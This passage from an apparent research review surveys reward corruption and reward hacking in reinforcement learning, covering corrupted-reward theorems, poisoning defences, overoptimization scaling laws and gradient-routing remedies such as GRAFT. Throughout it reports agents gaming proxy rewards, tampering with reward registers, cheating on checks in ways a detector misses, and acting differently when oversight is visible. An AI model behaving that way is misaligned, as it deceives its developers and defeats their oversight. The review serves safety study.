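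This assumption alone doesn't help much, even if the agent knows it and reasons carefully. Everitt and colleagues considered a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards as evidence, much as Christiano wanted a robot to treat presses of its reward button, and chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward. They also made the environment easy, in that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. In the worst case, the agent's average regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of risky states. An agent that simply maximises the observed reward does equally badly.

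Two corrupt states are enough to mislead an agent permanently. Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent decides to stay in the one that shows 1. It would observe the same rewards if that state were really worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 were really worth 1. In that case, the agent loses 0.9 at every step and never finds out, because returning to either state gives the same reading.

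This worst-case result doesn't mean that Bayesian agents usually fail. If an agent's initial beliefs about corruption are accurate, it does as well on average as any agent could with the same observations. But in the examples that worried Everitt and colleagues, the corrupt states were the ones the agent preferred, such as the shower, rather than a random scattering.

### Learning about the shower from the kitchen

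In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues instead propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. In state *s*, the agent receives the name of a randomly chosen state *s*′ and a reading of that state's reward. The reading is blank if *s*′ can't be observed from *s*.

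Corruption now depends on where the agent is when it gets the reading. In a safe state, every reading is correct or blank, and at most *q* of the risky states ever give a false one. A robot in the kitchen can therefore get a correct reading of the shower's reward, for example by asking a person there.

The learnability theorem applies to worlds with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. (The set of possible worlds must also be countable.) It requires that for every state *s*′, at least one of these conditions holds:

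- the agent can observe the reward of *s*′ from some safe state; or
- the agent can observe the reward of *s*′ from more than 2*q* states.

If so, some policy learns the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps. The same conditions are also enough for the Bayesian agent's average regret per step to fall to zero over time.

The main idea of the proof is that one reading from a safe state is enough to determine the correct answer. Without one, the agent takes a majority vote among more than 2*q* readings, which gives the correct answer because at most *q* of them are false.

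With *q* = 1, the agent needs readings from three states. If the shower's reward reads 1 from the bathroom but 0 from the kitchen and the hall, two of the three readings agree, so the true reward is 0. If the agent had readings only from the bathroom and the kitchen, it would know that one was false but not which.

Readings from two states can still be enough to identify the true rewards if they happen to agree. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. From both states, the agent reads that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. These values must be right, because both states would have to be corrupt for either value to be wrong. An ordinary agent would see each state's reward only from that state. It could rule out only the case where the first is worth 1 and the second 0, which would require two corrupt states, so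 three possibilities would remain.

The "finite number of steps" in the theorem can be very large. In the proof, the agent moves at random, and the expected number of steps is at most 4*D*|*A*|^(2*D*)|*S*|³, where |*S*| is the number of states, |*A*| is the number of actions, and *D* is the largest expected number of steps between any two states by the best route. With 100 states, four actions and a *D* of ten, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. An agent that explored sensibly would need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't give a figure.

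It also requires, for every state, either at least one trusted reading or a majority vote. In a world of 100 states, that could mean 100 careful evaluations. To need fewer, the agent has to generalise from the states people have evaluated to the rest, usually with a reward model. Everitt and colleagues left that case open, along with worlds that have infinitely many states.

### Which ways of learning values meet the conditions?

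Everitt and colleagues used the theorem to compare four ways an agent can learn what people want. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails if there is any corruption, because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state.

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, people can give the robot their evaluations in the lab, which is a safe state from which it can learn the reward of any state. This meets the first condition no matter how many other states are corrupt.

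An agent can also learn values from stories, such as news reports, novels and films, which describe what people do and how others respond. A story can describe almost any situation, and the agent can hear stories in many places, so it could realistically observe each state's reward from more than 2*q* states. In a few places the agent might hear only stories about its own greatness, but the stories it hears elsewhere would outnumber these and correct for them.

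Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case. A person who knows the true reward acts alongside the agent, which infers the reward from the person's actions. Those actions mostly carry information about states the person could soon reach, so too few states may provide evidence about any given reward. Suppose a robot can be in either of two rooms, and whenever it is in the second, it observes the person trying to stay there. The person may prefer that room, or the robot's sensors may be misreading the actions of a person who is trying to leave. Everitt and colleagues chose the probabilities of moving between the rooms so that both explanations predict the same observations. In the first room, the person's actions have no effect, so they provide no evidence either. If the robot considers a sensor fault unlikely, it stays in the second room, and it suffers the maximum regret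 if there is a fault. Everitt and colleagues needed a much more elaborate setup for this example than for the shower, and they conclude that cooperative agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

They judged semi-supervised learning and stories the safest of the four, and a combination of sources safer still. They pointed out that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories, and from their parents' evaluations.

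The comparison is persuasive for faulty sensors, which the assumption describes, but weaker for mistaken people. If an evaluator wrongly thinks a plagiarised painting is original, the robot will get the same false reading in the lab, the kitchen and the hall. By the theorem's definition all three are corrupt, and a majority vote doesn't help because all the votes come from the same mistake. Stories from a single culture could also share a prejudice. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators' errors probably need different assumptions, and note that the mirror-image argument still applies when every state can be corrupt in a consistent way.

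### Choosing at random among good options

When no trusted readings are available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, an idea they took from Jessica Taylor. Instead of choosing the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold δ. If only a few of those states are corrupt, it will probably avoid them. In the easy environments described above, with the best choice of δ, its average regret per step is at most

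1 − (1 − √(*q*/|*S*|))².

This is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are, so the method offers little protection against widespread corruption.

The paper's experiments tested quantilisation but not decoupled feedback. They used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and its empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table shows average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning takes the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time, and softmax chooses actions randomly, with a higher probability for those with higher estimates.

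| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, its average observed reward was 0.92, the same as the quantiliser's at δ = 0.8, so the difference showed only in the hidden true reward. The quantiliser's results varied widely between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile.

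With one goal tile, all three thresholds leave the same two candidates, the goal and the corrupt tile. An even choice between them would average 0.45. The reported averages are all lower and differ widely, so the agent in the experiment evidently didn't choose as evenly as the simple definition implies.

### How many trusted rewards does a learner need?

Later work on bandits has examined how many trusted rewards a player needs. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a player facing an attacker who can change any reward before the player observes it. The player can verify only some of the rewards to see their true values.

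Without verification, an attacker can make an efficient player lose reward in nearly every round by falsifying only about log *T* rewards in *T* rounds. The attacker chooses a bad arm and changes the observed reward of every other arm to zero. The player soon stops trying the arms that seem worthless, so the attacker has few rewards to falsify.

A similarly small number of true rewards is enough to undo the damage. The player verifies every reward until it is almost certain which arm is best, then plays that arm for the rest of the game and ignores the rewards it sees. Even if the attacker falsifies every unverified reward, this player's regret grows only with log *T*, as it would without an attack. It needs roughly (log *T*)/Δ² verifications for each inferior arm, where Δ is how much worse that arm is than the best one. For two arms that differ by 0.2, that is about 230 verifications in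 10,000 rounds and 345 in a million, ignoring constant factors. Rangi and colleagues also proved that no reliable player can succeed with a number of verifications that grows more slowly than log *T*.

This is the best evidence so far that a few trusted rewards can correct a signal that is wrong almost everywhere, but the result assumes that Δ stays fixed as the game gets longer. If the arms can be arbitrarily close, a player with at most *N* verifications can suffer regret proportional to *T*/√*N* against an attacker with no limits. The total of regret and verifications then grows at least as fast as *T*^(2/3). Krueger and colleagues found the same rate for a player who sees only the rewards it requests, with each request counted toward the total, so unverified rewards are no more useful than hidden ones against an unlimited attacker.

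Trusted rewards help more if the attacker is limited too. Rangi and colleagues designed an algorithm to defend against an attacker who can change rewards by at most *C* in total and must decide on each change before seeing which arm the player picks. Ignoring smaller factors, the algorithm's regret grows with *C* or with *T*/√*B*, whichever is less, where *B* is the number of verifications allowed. They left the extension from bandits to full reinforcement learning for future work.

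Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) used no trusted rewards in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*. They assumed that the true reward changes gradually between similar states, while corruption produces sudden jumps. In their test grids, the true reward rises by at most one point per step towards the goal, so a corrupt tile with an observed reward of 11 stands out next to tiles worth 6 and 7. Their algorithm flags the states that break the limit on gradual change most often or by the largest amounts, until the rest are consistent. It then replaces each flagged reward with the lowest value that its neighbours allow.

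In the first grid, an ordinary agent had an observed return of 73 but a true return of 48. The agent with the detector reached a true return of 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, but took 1.8 times as many episodes. In a second grid, where the best route crossed corrupt tiles, the agent with the detector also reached 64 and took about twice as many episodes.

The results depend heavily on the measure of similarity, which the designer has to supply. A real object of value, such as the phone among the sweet wrappers, also causes a sudden jump in reward and might be flagged as corrupt. A fault that raises the observed reward gradually over a whole region would go unnoticed. Trusted evaluations could settle such cases, and Mancuso and colleagues suggest asking a supervisor about the state where learning the true reward would most reduce the possible regret.

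### When the agent can affect its own evaluation

The learnability theorem guarantees that a policy for finding the true reward exists, but not that an ordinary learner will follow it. A robot trained on its observed reward has no reason to leave the shower for the lab, where the evaluation would be lower, so the designer may have to bring it back on a schedule the robot can't change. Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the agent's actions can't change which states are corrupt, and listed the opposite case as an open question.

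*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that pursue a goal while still learning what it is. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer determines the child's career. Reward is easier to get as a banker. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable. If the parents always agree, asking only reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable.

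An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it earns 1 if its side loses. The reward has a 50% chance of favouring white either way, so reversing it doesn't change which side it favours on average. The agent still gains, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but that the converse holds only when the set of possible environments is large enough.

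An agent that chooses which of its episodes people evaluate is in the same position as the child if two evaluators would disagree, or if one evaluator would judge differently on another day. Selecting the episodes at random, in a way the agent can't affect, removes this choice but doesn't stop the agent from changing what the evaluators think.

*Decoupled approval* addresses a simple form of that problem. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that can influence all of its feedback, including the trusted part. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor how good the other would be, given its long-term consequences, and learns only from the answer.

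Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent asks for a rating of the action it has just taken, it receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose it asks for a rating of a separately sampled action instead, and is still pressing the button half the time. The button adds an average of 5 to the ratings of both actions, so working averages 6 and pressing averages 5. Working is still rated 1 higher, which is the correct difference, so training makes it more common.

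Uesato and colleagues proved that if tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action the agent might ask about, each policy update is, on average, the same as it would be with uncorrupted feedback. This assumption holds for a button that raises all scores equally, but not when the agent has persuaded a supervisor to approve of button-pressing in particular. They acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption violate the assumption.

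*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relies on a person's actions instead of their evaluations. The agent can hand any decision to an advisor and observe what the advisor does. In corrupt states, both the reward and the advisor may be unreliable, so the agent must learn to avoid them. The advisor doesn't have to be an expert, but must avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one. The essay proves a limit on the agent's regret for environments with finitely many states. The robot could learn to avoid the shower from an advisor who never sends it there, even if nobody could reliably evaluate it once it was inside.

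## What do agents do when the reward they see differs from the reward they are scored on?

When an agent trains on a flawed reward, both the reward it sees and its true reward usually rise at first. In many experiments, the reward it sees then keeps rising while its true reward falls. Everitt and colleagues' theorems describe the worst that a false reward can do to any agent. Experiments show how ordinary training algorithms respond to a false reward, and some recent experiments also compare remedies.

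### Two curves from one run

In these experiments, researchers choose a reward to treat as true, build a worse version of it, and train the agent on that version. They log both rewards, much as Leike and colleagues kept a hidden performance function for each gridworld. They then plot the two against some measure of optimization pressure, such as the number of training steps, the size of the network, or how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

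The two rewards often have different units, so the useful comparison is between the directions of their curves. Suppose that at four points in training the proxy reward is 40, 70, 85 and 90, while the true reward is 40, 65, 60 and 30. A developer who sees only the proxy will pick the last version of the agent, but the second version earned 35 more points of true reward.

### Frozen reward models in Atari

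In an early example, Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent learned only from early labels and sometimes ended up playing endless rallies. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied the same failure across nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents learned from recorded human play and from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program read the game score to make these comparisons, up to 6,800 over 50 million steps.

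The researchers took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent had a good reward model from the first step, but it did not do significantly better in any game than an agent whose reward model had learned alongside it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed.

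This probably happened because the reward model had learned from clips of a different agent, and no new labels corrected it when the new agent found its errors. Even with new comparisons throughout training, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. However, reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that keeping a person in the training loop effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari. But most of their evidence comes from a judge that uses the true score and so can't be misled by clips of the agent's play. With human judges, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The judges tried to help by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this created what the researchers call "reward pits", where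 the agent repeats some fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge also penalised dying, which the game does not, so an agent that learned to stay alive at all costs, as the judge wanted, could lose points on the hidden score.

### A large model in place of the game score

Most language model output has no true score that researchers could hide from the model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Because the gold model could rate any answer, they could measure the true reward at as many points during optimisation as they liked.

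They optimised using best-of-*n* sampling and ordinary reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. To measure both methods on the same scale, they used *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing from 10 answers gives a *d* of 1.2 and choosing from 1,000 gives 2.4.

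The gain in the gold score followed two simple curves:

- for best-of-*n*, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*);
- for reinforcement learning, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

α reflects how much the true reward gains at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Each method has its own α and β. The true reward peaks where its slope is zero, which is at *d* = α/2β for best-of-*n* and *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2, or about 150 answers. Beyond that, choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from a larger sample gives a worse answer on average, even though its proxy score is higher.

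Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, and larger proxies allowed a higher true reward. This is encouraging for developers who hope to forecast the turning point from small runs. However, the setup favors the proxy because the gold model supplied the labels, so the proxy's errors come only from limited data and capacity. If people and the gold model make the same mistake in judging answers, an answer that exploits it scores well on both curves.

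### Nine plausible rewards

A forecast from a smooth curve fails if the true reward drops suddenly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for such drops in four simulators and wrote nine faulty rewards that a sensible designer might choose. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others replaced a consideration with a different measure of it, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. The researchers then trained networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

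| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic policy | Gives health too little weight | No |
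| Pandemic policy | Ignores political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Rewards survival with little shooting | No |
| Insulin dosing | Counts health risk instead of expense | Yes |

In the traffic simulator, cars from a slip road merge onto a motorway, and the agent controls some of them. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Stopping a car can raise the average speed, which is the proxy reward, even though that car never reaches its destination. In an invented example, 19 cars travel at 25 metres a second while one merges at 15, for an average of 24.5. If the merging car stops instead, the others can travel at 28, and the average rises to 26.6.

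The pandemic agent tightened social distancing rules early, before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but a government might struggle to justify rules against a threat nobody can see yet. The insulin case depends even more on whose reward counts as true. The larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues scored the result by its cost to a patient with little money, using $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment was still more expensive, though a well-insured patient would consider it an improvement.

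In Riverraid, the effect of a proxy also depended on how agent strength was measured. With the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, increasing network size did not reduce the true reward, but training one agent for longer raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. With the other proxy, larger networks shot less but flew so much better that they still scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock ran, which counted as surviving peacefully.

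In most cases the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation across episodes, which makes it hard to blame badly chosen proxies. The correlation was lower at the end of training than near the start, but still high. Only the proxy that rewarded average speed at the merge had a negative correlation with the true reward. A correlation describes the episodes a policy ordinarily produces, while training searches for the unusual ones where the proxy is highest, so checking a proxy against ordinary data gives a designer little protection.

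Pan and colleagues also asked whether a developer without the true reward could spot the bad policies. They tested simple detectors that measure how differently a new policy acts from a trusted policy of moderate quality. The chance that a detector ranked a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one ranged from 45% to 89%, where guessing gives 50%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The test was easier than real use, because one of the researchers had labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones. They added that if developers put such a detector into the training objective, it has to withstand the agent optimising against it.

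### A reward the agent can push around

In all of these experiments the agent can exploit a faulty reward but can't alter it. Amodei and colleagues had proposed a game in which the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one. The closest thing researchers have built is probably the simulator in *REALab* (2020).

REALab's tasks take place in a simulated 3D world with ordinary physics, and the feedback is part of that world. The designer's program stores each reward in a register by setting the distance between two blocks, a base and an offset, and the agent learns from the distance it then reads. Bumping the offset block makes the next reward wrong, while moving the base block makes every later reward wrong as well. The agent can move either block directly or by pushing another object into it. The experimenter still has the reward that the program was supposed to write.

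Uesato and colleagues ran their experiments on decoupled approval in this environment. Their proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating equally. The blocks come fairly close to meeting that condition, because the effect of pushing a block does not depend on which action the supervisor was rating. Success with blocks would therefore be weak evidence that decoupled approval works when the agent has persuaded the supervisor.

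*REALab* also discusses using its simulator as a unit test, a quick check that a method must pass before anyone relies on it. Designers can protect the registers as they might protect a real sensor, by putting them out of reach or having several programs check one another's blocks. But there are far fewer ways to tamper with two blocks than with a person. An agent is also less likely to stumble on tampering in the simulator, because the registers are separate from the task, whereas a household robot deals with its evaluator all day. Adding a meter that reports tampering, even one with a limited number of uses, would assume that human supervisors can always find tampering if they try hard enough.

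### Diamonds, ghosts and visible oversight

Christiano's guarantee for counterfactual oversight requires that the agent can't tell which episodes people will check. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues deliberately removed that condition in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They present their experiment as a case of scalable oversight, citing both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2016 work on semi-supervised reinforcement learning across environments.

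The agent moves on a five-by-five board with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. The episode ends when it reaches either, or after 32 steps. The true reward is 1 for the diamond and −1 for the ghost, shrinking by 3% with each step. At the start of each episode, the simulator independently places each of these two squares under oversight with probability *p*. If the agent ends on a square under oversight, the trainer learns whether it reached the diamond or the ghost. If it reaches one that is not under oversight, the trainer learns only that it reached one of the two. The agent sees which squares are under oversight before it moves.

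The obvious reward is −1 for reaching a ghost that the trainer can identify and 1 for reaching anything else. An agent trained on this reward learns to avoid ghosts under oversight, but to walk to an unsupervised ghost if it is closer than the diamond. Suppose an unsupervised ghost is two steps away and the diamond is five. Reaching the ghost earns 0.94 in training and reaching the diamond earns 0.86, so the agent goes to the ghost and gets a true reward of −0.94.

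Discarding the episodes with unknown endings works no better. At *p* = 10%, neither square is under oversight in 81% of episodes. The trainer discards those in which the agent reaches a square and keeps only the failures, so the agent never trains on a success when neither square is under oversight. Below 40% oversight, agents trained this way failed to learn the right behaviour however long they trained.

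### Deciding where a network learns

Cloud and colleagues left the reward indifferent between the two squares and controlled where in the network the agent learned about each. In ordinary training, the algorithm computes a gradient *g* for every parameter θ of the network, which gives the direction of change that would make well-rewarded actions more likely, and moves all the parameters that way. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask *m*,

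θ ← θ + η*mg*,

where η is the step size and *m* depends on the episode. With *m* = 0 the parameter stays as it was, though it still takes part in choosing actions.

The policy contains two smaller networks, or experts, and a gate that mixes their outputs:

output = *w* × (diamond expert) + (1 − *w*) × (ghost expert).

The gate sets *w*, a number between 0 and 1, from the state of the board. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching either the diamond or the ghost, whether or not it is identified. After an episode that ends on an identified diamond, the mask blocks all changes to the ghost expert, and training pushes *w* towards 1. After an identified ghost, the mask blocks all changes to the diamond expert, and training pushes *w* towards 0. After an unidentified ending, the whole network trains as usual. After training, the researchers fix *w* at 1, which disconnects the ghost expert.

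With this change, the agent went for diamonds even on boards with no oversight. At 5% oversight it did about as well as the other two methods at 30%, and it learned something useful even at 1%. Some of the other methods' improvement at higher levels of oversight was an artefact, because more of the boards used for scoring had oversight at those levels.

In a third comparison, the trainer could identify every ending but saw only a random fraction *p* of the episodes and discarded the rest. This is the baseline that the semi-supervised reinforcement learning experiment proposed by Amodei and colleagues is meant to beat. With *p* at 10%, the baseline needed three to four times as many training steps to match gradient routing, but it eventually earned about 0.2 more per episode. Disconnecting the ghost expert in gradient routing leaves an agent that seeks diamonds but has never learned to avoid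 ghosts, so it walks into any ghost on its shortest path. A developer who can make the checks truly random and train for longer would do better with ordinary rewards.

The method relies on each unlabelled episode mainly training the appropriate part of the network, even without a label. Cloud and colleagues suggest this happens through an effect they call absorption. Once a few labelled episodes have made one part of the network good at reaching ghosts, that part also drives the behaviour in similar unlabelled episodes, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. They found something similar in language models. When they confined learning about the word "California" to one of a model's internal dimensions, that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. In the gridworld, however, absorption was not enough without the gate. With routing alone, the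 experts specialised early in training but on average became similar again later.

They also describe a difficulty that larger systems are likely to face. Skills overlap, so removing the part of a system that can attack a computer may also remove its ability to defend one. Removing only the inclination to misuse a skill avoids this problem, but the rest of the system then has to handle situations it wasn't trained for, because the deleted part used to handle them.

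### A detector with a blind spot

Language models trained by reinforcement learning face a messier form of the same problem. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how developers correct reward hacking by repairing the environments that models exploit. The institute expects these repairs to leave the exploits that are harder to catch, and suggests deliberately flawed benchmarks as one way to study this.

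Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, built tests where these two rewards differ. In the main one, the model Qwen3-8B solves arithmetic puzzles and submits each solution along with the code that checks it. It earns the full reward if the check passes, so it can also earn that reward by tampering with the check or the problem. A second check, which the model never sees, gives the true reward. A detector flags every case of the crudest of the three ways to cheat and never flags the other two.

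Developers would naturally penalise the flagged solutions. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a puzzle. One is honest and correct, one contains cheating that the detector misses, three contain cheating that it flags, and three fail. With no penalty, the five that pass each get an advantage of +0.77 under GRPO, the algorithm from the majority-vote example. If the penalty removes the reward from the flagged three, the honest solution and the unflagged cheat each get an advantage of +1.73. The penalty has more than doubled the push towards both, and the model will drift to whichever is easier for it to produce.

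In the experiment, the penalty eliminated the flagged kind of cheating, but about 26% of solutions then contained a kind the detector could not detect. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Ward and colleagues also ranked the models produced by the other methods as a developer would, by visible reward minus twice the rate of flagged cheating. The top-ranked model, which was trained with the penalty, had no flagged cheating but actually cheated on 28% of its attempts.

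Their own method, which they call GRAFT, uses the detector to decide which parameters learn from a solution and leaves its reward alone:

1. The developers freeze the original model and add two small sets of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to throw away. In Qwen3-8B the two together come to about 0.7% of the model's size.
2. The model writes solutions with both sets switched on, and the flawed reward scores them.
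3. Both sets learn from unflagged solutions. Only the disposable set learns from flagged ones, with updates of twice the usual size.
4. Between these updates, the model practises in a second environment, where it can't cheat, with only the permanent set switched on.
5. After training, the developers delete the disposable set.

The doubling in step 3 makes up for the half of the network that isn't learning. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged cheating more slowly than other behaviour, so the detector would still act as a mild penalty.

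| Version of the model | Cheating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Flawed reward, no remedy | More than half |
| Penalty for flagged solutions | About 26%, none of it flagged |
| Both sets learn from everything, one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | Up to 38%, of the flagged kind |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |

On a version of the puzzles with no way to cheat, the GRAFT model solved about 16 percentage points more than the model it started from, matching the best of the other methods. The fourth row shows that deleting half of the new neurons removed much less cheating without the routing, so the deletion alone does not explain the whole reduction.

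Ward and colleagues also compared GRAFT with two other remedies. Inoculation prompting tells or allows the model to cheat during training, then drops the instruction afterwards. Preventative steering adds a pattern associated with cheating to the model's internal activity during training, then removes it. Models trained with either method cheated less but still cheated, and they solved fewer puzzles than models trained with GRAFT. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, models trained with each method solved about as many puzzles, and inoculation prompting prevented cheating as well as GRAFT did. GRAFT's advantage over inoculation prompting, a much simpler technique, may therefore be confined to environments where cheating is always available.

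### Why routing works, and when it fails

An unflagged cheat still earns the full reward under GRAFT, and the permanent set is still trained on it. The method can succeed only if such cheats are rare or have little effect. They were rare in the main test because the model soon found a crude form of cheating that earned the full reward, and no other form could earn more. Under the penalty, the crude form no longer earned the full reward, which created an incentive to find other forms.

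This explanation doesn't cover every result. In some tests with a much smaller model, unflagged cheating continued throughout training but largely disappeared when the researchers deleted the disposable set. They suggest that the disposable set learns something general about cheating, which either weakens the updates from unflagged cheats or draws them into the set, as in absorption. They consider their evidence for both ideas limited. In two other coding environments, the model cheated more than the original before the disposable set was deleted, partly by a method not seen in training. After the deletion, it cheated at roughly the original rate. The researchers also tried five other versions of the instructions, less like those used in training, and the extra cheating appeared with only one of them.

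The small-model tests covered six toy tasks. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and gets an extra 0.1 for each of four emphasis words it uses. The detector misses one of the four. Penalising flagged answers, or leaving them out of training, produced models that cheated almost entirely in ways the detector missed. Models trained with GRAFT cheated least, but they often did worse at the task itself than models trained with the penalty. They still cheated less than the penalised models when the detector caught only a tenth of the cases it could recognise.

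The second environment is the most awkward requirement, because a developer who could easily build a task without exploitable flaws would have less need of the method. For the puzzles, Ward and colleagues used ordinary programming problems as the second environment. Leaving these out made no significant difference, though the researchers suspect it would in longer training. In the toy tasks, however, when the model didn't practise in the form in which the developers would use it, its ability at the task fell almost to zero in two of the six and below its starting level in another. The second environment doesn't strictly have to be flawless, since the main results on the toy tasks came from practising in the flawed environment itself, with a penalty for flagged answers in that part of training only.

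The model must also keep producing some honest work. In one version of a sorting task, it learned to cheat on every attempt, which left no correct answers to train the permanent set on. The penalty worked slightly better there because it made honest attempts worthwhile again. The cheating that the detector flags must also be similar enough to the cheating it misses. When the researchers swapped which forms of cheating the detector could see, two of the toy tasks gave much the same result as before, but in a third the finished model cheated about 60% of the time.

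A final experiment used no reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models' work on programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and a fifth of the cheating was labelled. The researchers then told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never did, while the original model and one trained on perfectly cleaned records each cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, the differences were small, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly. The researchers ran each training method only once.

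Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties were known to backfire, so their results don't show how often that happens in practice. Their detectors in the reinforcement learning tests were simple rules, whereas a developer would probably use another language model, whose mistakes are harder to describe. GRAFT also lets the model cheat freely until training ends. This is harmless in an arithmetic puzzle, but an agent with access to real computer systems could do damage before anyone deletes the disposable neurons.

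## Does a high hidden score show that the agent learned from the feedback?

A high hidden score does not by itself show that the agent learned from its labels, which is what a hidden-reward test should measure. The score also rises if the agent picks up the task from the game, its training algorithm, the data it started with, or a researcher who was watching the score. In one case, a language model gained 21 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark when its rewards were random, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers.

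### What the game gives away

The most obvious leak is the score printed on the screen. A reward model that receives those pixels can learn that the judge prefers clips in which the digits go up, perhaps from only a few comparisons, without learning that destroying an enemy ship is good. That fact about the display wouldn't help the agent in a kitchen, where no score is shown. To test whether a trained reward model relies on the digits, an experimenter can cover them and check whether its predictions get worse.

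The information an agent gets from episodes that end on failure is harder to notice. Many environments stop when the agent dies or falls over, and Christiano and colleagues found that this revealed something about the task to their agents even when the reward was hidden. Most algorithms count the reward after an episode ends as zero. If a reward model predicts mostly positive rewards, even meaningless ones, an agent that falls over early collects less total reward, so it learns to stay upright.

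To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes. Their simulated robots kept going after a fall, and the agent had to learn from comparisons that the true reward penalized falling. In Atari, the game still restarted after the last life, but the agent got no signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over, so it experienced one endless episode. Except in Pong, the program that stood in for human judges counted a penalty at each restart, so the agent could still learn that dying was bad, but only from the feedback.

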